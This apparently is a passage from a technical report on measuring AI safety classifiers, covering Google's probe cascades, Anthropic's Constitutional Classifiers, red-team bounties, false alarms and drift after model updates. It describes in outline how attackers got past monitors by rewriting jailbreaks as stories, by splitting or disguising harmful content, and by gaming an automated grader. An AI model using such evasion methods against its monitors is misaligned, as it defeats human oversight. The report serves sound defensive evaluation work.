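McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler cascade that sends a larger model the prompts whose probe scores are closest to the median. For all but the most capable of the larger models, combining the probe with the larger model worked better than using either alone. However, exactly half of the items in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score was likely to be near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, nearly all those near the median would be plainly low-stakes, and the larger model would mostly receive easy cases instead of uncertain ones. A developer would need to choose which range of scores to send to the larger model using data with a realistic share of high-stakes conversations.

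### Attacks that no method reliably stopped

Google concluded that every method remained vulnerable to at least 1% of the public jailbreaks. The maximum probe appears to be an exception because it missed only 0.8%, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Google suspects that label errors explain some of the misses. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are less informative than the same number of independent prompts would be, because Google made them by applying a list of known jailbreak techniques to a much smaller set of harmful requests.

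Narrative attacks worked far more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story, and another model checked that Gemini's answer was still harmful, so that harmless rewrites would not count as successful attacks. Among the classifiers that flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary long prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest miss rate, at 21%. The windowed probe missed 42%.

Google calls this condition adaptive red teaming, but the final version makes only one attempt per request and does not react to the classifier. In an earlier version, the attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor. Google compared this with making ten separate first attempts. If M of N first attempts at a request succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

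1 − (1 − M/N)^10.

Separate attempts worked better than the adaptive procedure on average across 100 requests, so Google dropped the extra turns. This was a reasonable simplification, but the published miss rates describe an attacker who tries only once, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the story. If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, a single attempt has a 20% chance of success, while ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

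## Anthropic's two-stage classifier and the traffic each stage sees

Google tested its cascade on stored prompts, whereas Anthropic has run one on live traffic from its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's cascade is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. A language model uses these rules to write examples of allowed and forbidden content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples.

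The 2025 system checked the user's prompt with one classifier and Claude's reply with another, and it could stop the reply midway. Attackers found ways to split or disguise harmful content so that neither classifier recognised it. In 2026 Anthropic switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, and then divided the work between two stages to save computation. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model.

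Anthropic measured these systems with public chat logs, stored attacks, live traffic and paid attackers. The published figures are easy to misread because each method measures something different and the best-known results often come from different versions of the system.

### Thresholds set on public chats

WildChat is a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. For its 2026 comparisons, Anthropic generally set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A classifier then can't look better at catching attacks simply because it flags more of everything. The method needs no labels if nearly all the chats are harmless, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a classifier misses.

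A threshold this strict depends on very few chats. In a sample of 10,000, only the ten highest-scoring chats would be refused, so the true refusal rate has a relative standard error of about 32%. With 100,000 chats it is about 10%.

The refusal rate on WildChat also differs from the rate in production. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two systems Anthropic set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on one set of harmless chats can therefore have different rates on another.

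In 2025 Anthropic used a looser rule. It tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most stored attacks while staying within limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the system to flag up to 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts. That is about 13 times the increase in refusals that Anthropic then measured on its own traffic.

### Stored attacks

A static attack set lets a developer compare many classifiers on the same attacks with little extra work. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic combined known jailbreak techniques into prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. It removed prompts that failed even against a version of Claude trained to answer everything. The test used 5,681 prompts built with techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to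 4.4%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the builder chose the attacks. In a random tenth of the prompts that paid attackers wrote, only about 14% succeeded against a closely related version of Claude without classifiers. Many of those prompts contained failed attempts or reworded questions, and even the version trained to answer everything gave a harmful answer to only 16%. The fall from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers help against the chosen attacks, but neither number estimates how often a real attack would work.

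The 2026 test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers who had contributed no training data. This separates test data from training data better than splitting the exchanges at random, because one person tends to reuse the same tricks. But Anthropic cut the data to a maximum of 20,000 tokens, so the test leaves out prompts as long as those that defeated Google's attention probe. The attackers had also been working against other classifiers, as in Anthropic's study of low-compute monitors.

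Another problem is how to score a reply that the classifier stops partway through. The 2026 test counts an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, even if the user has already seen something harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that this may underestimate the attacks' success rate. It had measured this effect on the 2025 system, which blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks. In 117 cases, or 1.2% of all attacks, the text shown before the block was already harmful. By comparison, the system did not block 3.3% of attacks.

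### What 0.38% and 0.05% measure

In 2025 Anthropic ran its classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the final two-stage system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the earlier figure, but the two are not comparable. The earlier figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of queries, for a different Claude model and a wider range of weapons. The older design that Anthropic rebuilt for the 2026 paper is a fairer baseline. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so 0.05% is a drop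 of about a third. Two intermediate systems had even lower rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Anthropic's summary also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper reports it as the share of all queries flagged and describes no labelling of those queries. The relation is

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

Harmful queries are surely rare, so the FPR cannot be much above 0.05%, and it could be lower. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct and the FPR would be 0.04%.

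This upper limit is the most useful result of a shadow deployment, and it comes from real traffic without labels. The 0.05% figure doesn't measure recall, because a system that missed every harmful query could have the same flag rate. Shadow deployment also doesn't show how people respond to refusals. Once the system starts blocking, some users will rephrase and resend the same request, which could raise the flag rate.

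### Vulnerabilities per red-team query

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype in its first large red-teaming programme and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

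The prototype, however, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% increase came from a later system, which these attackers never tried to break. A third version, built for the prototype's wider range of weapons, refused 1.74% of traffic and did better on stored attacks, but nobody had attacked it directly either. Anthropic's 2025 results therefore don't show that any one system was this hard to break and also refused this little traffic.

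Red teaming can still find failures that a stored test would miss. One apparent success came from a software error that delivered up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The most successful participants mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected terms.

In 2026 Anthropic compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that get a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows exact Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

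| System | Model protected | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% |
| First two-stage system | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% |
| Final two-stage system | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% |

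Anthropic reports that the exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The equivalent figure for the final system compared with the older design is about 15%. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers the figure to about 4.5%. The newer designs are probably better as a group, but these counts aren't enough to rank them.

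Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. One attacker may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, so there are far fewer independent attempts than queries.

The campaigns differed in other ways besides the classifier. The two-stage systems protected different models, and four of the eight questions were new. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers the old questions with their grading rubrics, which should have helped them. It also replaced limited credits with free access. If free access led attackers to send more queries for each success, the success rate per query would fall even if the classifier were no stronger.

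Anthropic's query count includes only queries from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude anyone using the free access for other work. Because refusals depend on the classifier under attack, the count could omit a skilled attacker who rarely triggered it.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teaming results depend on the people, time and rewards involved as well as on the system.

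### How the first stage changes the second stage's data

In the first two-stage system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it accounted for 77% of the total because it processed every exchange. Replacing it with a probe eliminated most of the first stage's compute.

Anthropic set the second stage's threshold on unfiltered WildChat conversations, but in use the second stage receives only what the first stage escalates. Suppose a second-stage classifier would flag 500 of a million harmless exchanges if it ran on all of them, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05%. If the first stage escalates 100,000 of the million, including all 500, the second stage's FPR on the escalated exchanges is 0.5%, ten times its FPR on the unfiltered ones. The FPR of the whole system is still 0.05%.

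If the two stages' false alarms were unrelated, only about 50 of the 500 would be escalated. The second stage's FPR would stay at 0.05%, and the system's FPR would fall to 0.005%. The unfiltered test gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the errors of its two stages are related. The single exchange classifier, which ran on all production traffic, refused 0.038% of it. The first two-stage system refused 0.036%, although its second stage ran on only a tenth of traffic. If the errors were unrelated, the rate would more likely have dropped to around 0.004%. The comparison is rough, because the classifiers came from different base models and Anthropic measured them at different times. As a share of the traffic the second stage received, the first two-stage system refused about 0.36%. The final system, which escalated about 5.5% of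 traffic, refused 0.9% of what it escalated.

If a developer sets the threshold on unfiltered chats so that the second stage alone flags 0.1% of WildChat, the cascade will flag at most 0.1% of WildChat, because filtering can only remove flags. But if the cascade flags far fewer chats than the developer would accept, a lower threshold would have caught more attacks.

Recall depends on overlap too. As with the stages of the face detector,

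system recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on the harmful items that the first stage escalates.

The second factor is a conditional recall. Suppose each stage catches 900 of the same 1,000 harmful exchanges when a tester runs it alone.

| Overlap between the stages' misses | Missed by both | Second-stage recall on escalated items | System recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 100 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
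| Misses are unrelated | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| No item is missed by both | 0 | 89% | 80% |

Multiplying the two stages' recalls gives 81% in every row, which is correct only in the second. The separate recalls narrow the system's recall to between 80% and 90%, and measuring it exactly requires testing both stages on the same items.

The table also shows why different errors aren't always an advantage. Anthropic found that its probe and a separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This difference helps when the system averages their scores, since one can make up for the other, but it doesn't help when the probe fails to escalate an attack. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to escalate nearly every attack, which is acceptable because escalation alone doesn't cause a refusal.

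### The test set each stage needs

Testing the first stage requires a random sample of all traffic, which gives the escalation rate without any labels. It also requires harmful items collected independently of the first stage. If the builder takes them from exchanges the first stage has already escalated, its measured recall will be 100% by construction. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the company's internal red-team data, which avoids this problem only to the extent that those attacks resemble future ones.

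To test the second stage, the tester needs the part of that sample that the real first stage escalates. In the example with 0.5% false alarms, 200,000 random exchanges would yield 20,000 escalated ones and about 100 false alarms, enough for a relative standard error of 10%. Running the second stage on 20,000 unfiltered exchanges would use the same amount of second-stage computation but produce about ten false alarms. The tester also needs the harmful items that the first stage escalates, which are 900 of the 1,000 in the recall example. The other 100 count only toward the recall of the whole system.

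Testers should record each item's first-stage score so that they can rebuild the second-stage test set if the first-stage threshold changes. If a developer lowered that threshold and the share of exchanges escalated rose from 10% to 20%, half of the second stage's input would be exchanges that its old test set excluded.

Anthropic's final system combines the two scores to decide on an escalated exchange, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the language model, so a test of the language model alone would not measure the system's decisions. All escalated exchanges also have fairly high probe scores, so the probe may rank them less well than it ranks unfiltered data, as in Cook's simulations. The best weights for the whole stream may therefore not be the best for escalated exchanges.

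### False alarms for chemists, biologists and security staff

An average over all traffic can hide a high error rate for a small group of users. Anthropic tested its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the MMLU questions, which are at school and college level, and 26% of the GPQA questions, which are at graduate level. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused.

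These rates are consistent with the 0.38% increase on ordinary traffic because such questions are rare. If the classifiers flag 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, those questions can make up at most about 1.5% of conversations, since a larger share would by itself push the increase above 0.38%. A chemist could find the system almost unusable without any visible effect on the average. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of the benchmark questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be the smaller classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

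Classifiers that refuse the same share of general chat can still differ in how often they flag harmless scientific requests. In 2026 Anthropic found that its probe flagged more of these requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat. Harmless material unrelated to science can also set off the filters. Anthropic warned Sonnet 4.5 users that git commit hashes, other encoded data and complicated system prompts could do so. A test set of hard negatives should include such material.

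Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has much broader classifiers, which also cover cybersecurity. When they flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 50 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one trigger.

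Block rates again varied widely between subjects. An unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 MMLU questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects were chosen, and the samples are too small to show that high-school biology questions are more likely to be blocked than virology questions. But the test leaves little doubt that ordinary biology questions were usually blocked.

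In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. It then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

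In cybersecurity, the false positive rate depends on whose definition of "harmless" the tester uses. Anthropic divides security work into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. It intends to block high-risk uses, which include penetration testing, an authorised attack on a client's systems to find weaknesses. A professional penetration tester would regard a block as a false alarm, but under Anthropic's policy it is a correct flag. Anthropic also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin. A test set for such a classifier needs separate labels for what the policy forbids and what would actually be harmful, because with a single label, blocks on legitimate users would be counted as successes.

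The margin grew after Amazon researchers got around the safeguards in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure comes from a known attack, so it may not hold for variations of that attack. Anthropic gives no number for the extra false alarms.

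## When the model, the interface or the traffic changes after release

Anthropic retrained the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 soon after release, but a test score can go out of date even if the classifier stays the same. The developer may update the language model whose activations the classifier reads, or apply the classifier to a new kind of text. Users may also start writing differently.

### A new model under an old classifier

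A classifier that reads a language model's embeddings or activations is tied to one version of that model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tests how much change such a classifier can tolerate. It takes 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of most of them. It then imitates a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

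The AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues argue that standard monitoring would miss such failures, but this seems too strong, because a drop in average confidence of that size would be unmistakable in a test set of 2,000 comments. However, someone who tracked only confidence would think the damage much smaller than it was, because accuracy had fallen to 52%.

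The noise probably does not resemble a real update. Sahoo and colleagues describe the amount that broke the classifier (σ = 0.02) as a rotation of about 1°. But their formula adds random noise separately to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, against an embedding of length 1. That turns the embedding by about 31°. They also report near-chance AUCs when every embedding moves the same distance in one direction. This is hard to explain, because a linear classifier's scores would all change by almost the same amount and keep nearly the same order. They warn that their noise may not reflect real updates, and list the size of real drift as unknown.

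Studies of real updates have found much less damage to the ranking. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by up to 35° between four base models and their successors, yet probes trained on the base models kept similar AUCs. A probe that points 35° away from the new direction still picks up about 82% (cos 35°) of the difference along it. Independent noise on every item does more damage because it can reorder the items.

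Some model updates degrade probes much more often than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two language models and applied twelve common changes to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUC by 5 points or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but encoded differently.

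A threshold set before an update may no longer give the intended false positive rate (FPR), even if the classifier still ranks prompts in the same order. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold 2.33 above their mean to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, including those of harmful prompts, the AUC doesn't change but the FPR rises to about 15%.

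Shire and Kim (2026) tested 16 pairs of public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. In one case, the false positive rate (FPR) rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC changed by at most 0.6 points in all 18 main tests. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group. In the second group, it doubled in two tests and halved in one. The groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results don't show which updates are safer.

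This failure takes little work to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold, which brought the FPR back to its target in all nine tests of the first group. Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore recall. For Duan's harmfulness probes, median recall at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 points after updates, although the median AUC fell by only 2.4. A developer therefore also needs to rescore stored harmful prompts.

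### The same guardrail on prompts, reasoning and agent records

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may want to run an existing guardrail on that text too. *TRACE* compares 18 guardrails on prompts, reasoning and final answers. It gave 1,993 prompts to four models, two of them altered so they rarely refuse, and kept 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote.

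| Guardrail | F1, prompts | F1, reasoning | F1, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| NemotronGuard | 86.0% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

WildGuard and NemotronGuard score almost the same on prompts but 18 points apart on reasoning, so a developer could not have used a prompt test to choose between them.

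Part of the average drop occurs because F1 depends on prevalence. About 57% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 46% of the reasoning texts. A guardrail with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 15% on both would have an F1 of about 84% on the prompts and 81% on the reasoning texts. The difference in prevalence accounts for perhaps three of the nine points.

The definition of harm may also differ. A model's reasoning can describe a dangerous plan in detail before the model refuses to help, and a guardrail trained on answers has no rule for classifying such text. The labelling models received the prompt, reasoning and answer together, while the guardrails classified the reasoning without the answer.

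Agent records can cause a much larger drop. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on ATBench, which contains long records of agents' actions, and on two benchmarks where the guardrail must judge whether behaviour breaks a supplied policy.

| Guardrail | Trained mainly on | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | prompts and replies | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
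| AgentDoG-4B | agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | five versions of each case | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

On eight ordinary tests of prompts and replies, the same Qwen3Guard model scored between 66% and 86%. Its confidence was also unreliable on the new tests, where the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 40 to 49 points, compared with 2 to 9 points on the ordinary tests. A developer who used its confidence to choose cases for human review would have chosen the wrong ones.

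Pham and colleagues built UniGuard by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in up to five forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. Part of the training makes the model's internal representations of a case more similar across these forms. Without that part, average F1 on the three new benchmarks fell from 68.7% to 48.2%. On the ordinary tests, UniGuard lost an average of only 0.35 points.

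These results show that a guardrail can learn new formats without forgetting old ones, but the formats were not entirely new. UniGuard had already trained on synthetic agent records, so ATBench tested it on a different style of agent record, not on an entirely new format. The two policy benchmarks also change what counts as a violation, so it is hard to tell how much of Qwen3Guard's failure on them was due to format. Length can also be an obstacle, as Google's attention probe showed on million-token prompts.

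### Drift in online comments

In the third kind of change, the traffic changes while the model and the format stay the same. *DriftGuard* compares recent comments with an older reference set and raises an alarm if any of several measures crosses its threshold. The paper tests this method on two shifts. The first test applies a classifier trained on earlier comments from the Civil Comments collection to comments from 2017. The second applies a classifier trained on the Jigsaw toxic comments to DynaHate, which contains hate speech written to fool classifiers.

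| What the monitor measures | Needs labels or annotations | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in character sequences | no | no alarm | no alarm |
| Attacks on identity groups | yes | alarm | not available |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | no | no alarm | alarm |
| Average toxicity score and share flagged | no | no alarm | alarm |
| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | yes | alarm | alarm |

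The monitor of character sequences missed even a switch to another dataset, which suggests that its threshold was too high. On the later Civil Comments, only the monitors that need labels or annotations raised an alarm. This is more worrying, because a platform without fresh labels would have noticed nothing. *DriftGuard* suggests using delayed reviews or disagreement between models when labels are not yet available, but its experiments used true labels.

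After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent labelled comments. The selection favours toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, but also includes harmless comments it is likely to flag and comments whose predicted labels are uncertain. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, gave 85.0% and 81.7%, so most of the gain on DynaHate came from using recent labels rather than from how the comments were selected.

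Some of the DynaHate gain may come from the thresholds alone. *DriftGuard* set the retrained classifiers' thresholds on recent labelled data, aiming for 85% recall, but kept the old classifier's threshold, which was set on older data. The published accuracy and recall also imply that the FPR rose from about 63% to 71%, which would be too high for most platforms. On Civil Comments the FPR stayed at about 21%, so the smaller gain there seems more genuine.

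### Checking accuracy without new labels

The Suitability Filter, which Pouget and colleagues designed for classifiers in general, tries to determine from unlabelled traffic whether a classifier is still accurate enough. It works in four steps.

1. For each item, compute 12 signals from the classifier's output. These include its highest class probability, the entropy of its probabilities and the gap between its two highest raw scores. None of them requires the true label.
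2. On a labelled set from the original data, train a logistic regression to predict from the signals whether the classifier was right. The result is an estimated probability of correctness for any item.
3. Average these probabilities over a separate test set and over the recent traffic. If the estimates are well calibrated, each average is close to the classifier's accuracy on that data.
4. Test whether accuracy on the recent traffic is at most a margin m below accuracy on the test set.

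The last step is a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than m, and declares the classifier suitable only if the data are strong evidence against this. With averages a for recent traffic and b for the test set, variances s_a² and s_b², and sample sizes n_a and n_b, the statistic for this one-sided Welch's t-test is

t = (a − b + m) / √(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b).

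Suppose each sample has 2,000 items, the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the developer accepts a drop of up to 3 points. If the average probability falls from 90% to 88.5%, t is about 3.2 and the filter rates the classifier as suitable. If it falls to 87.5%, t is about 1.1, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the filter returns "inconclusive" even though the estimated drop is within the margin.

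The guarantee depends on the calibration in step three. Suppose the estimates are right on the test set but 2 points too high on recent traffic. In the first example the true accuracy is then 86.5%, a drop of 3.5 points, and the filter has approved a classifier it should not have. Pouget and colleagues propose correcting the margin with a small labelled sample of recent items:

corrected m = m + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on recent data).

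Here the corrected margin is 1 point, t is about −1.1, and the filter no longer approves the classifier. But measuring the overestimate with 200 labels would give a standard error of roughly 2 points, nearly as large as the margin. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take several thousand labels, enough for the developer to measure accuracy directly.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction and with a margin of zero. At the 5% level, it wrongly approved 1.8% of the unsuitable cases for shifted satellite images and 3.1% for shifted images of cells. On satellite images, it never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points in about 8,400 tests, but those tests are far from independent because the nearly 29,000 satellite experiments all reuse 46 groups of images and three trained models. The filter wrongly approved 0.2% of the unsuitable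 cases for toxic comments, but all of those comments came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about drift in moderation.

### Changes that leave the signals alone

A new policy is the clearest example of a change the filter cannot detect. If a platform changes its rules and users keep writing the same posts, the classifier's outputs and all 12 signals stay the same. Even a change like the earlier one, which altered one label in five, would not affect t. More unlabelled data would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Pouget and colleagues limit their method to covariate shift, so it does not cover a change in prevalence either.

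Because the filter tracks only accuracy, it could approve a classifier that has started to miss every example of a rare harm. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. If an attacker finds wording that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence, each successful attack will raise the estimated accuracy.

### Keeping a test set current

Some changes can't be detected without labels, so a developer has to keep labelling recent traffic even when no monitor raises an alarm. It helps to maintain two test sets, a fixed one for comparing versions of a classifier and a rolling random sample for tracking current traffic. For rare harms, the rolling sample can use the score-based designs described for moderation audits.

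Suppose the old and new versions have these recalls:

| | Fixed set from last year | Sample from last month |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 80% |
| New version | 88% | 86% |

A developer who compared the old version's original score with the new version's latest one would see a fall from 90% to 86% and might cancel the release. Running both versions on both test sets shows that the traffic has become harder and that the new version handles it better than the old one does.

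For each item, the developer should record the collection date, the kind of text and the version of the policy used to label it. The developer should also store the text, not only its embedding, because an updated model will produce a different embedding. With these records, most changes require only part of the work of building a new test set.

| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The underlying model is quantised | Rescore the stored items and check the threshold |
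| The underlying model is fine-tuned or replaced | Rescore the stored items, reset the threshold on harmless ones and measure recall on harmful ones |
| The classifier is applied to a new kind of text | Collect and label items of that kind |
| The policy changes | Relabel every item the change could affect, and keep the old labels with their dates |
| A monitor raises an alarm or a new attack appears | Label a fresh random sample and add the new attacks as a separate group |

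A model update alone requires no relabelling, because the labels describe the text. Duan recommends a new check by default after fine-tuning, while Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain the classifier after every update. The evidence from real updates supports checking every time but retraining only when the classifier fails the check.

Automatic labels can reduce the human labeling needed to keep the classifier current. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows prompts over ten months and describes a jailbreak detector that trains on human labels for the first month and on its own labels after that. It matched a detector trained on human labels throughout. The rolling test sample still needs human labels, because a detector scored against its own labels would always appear perfect.
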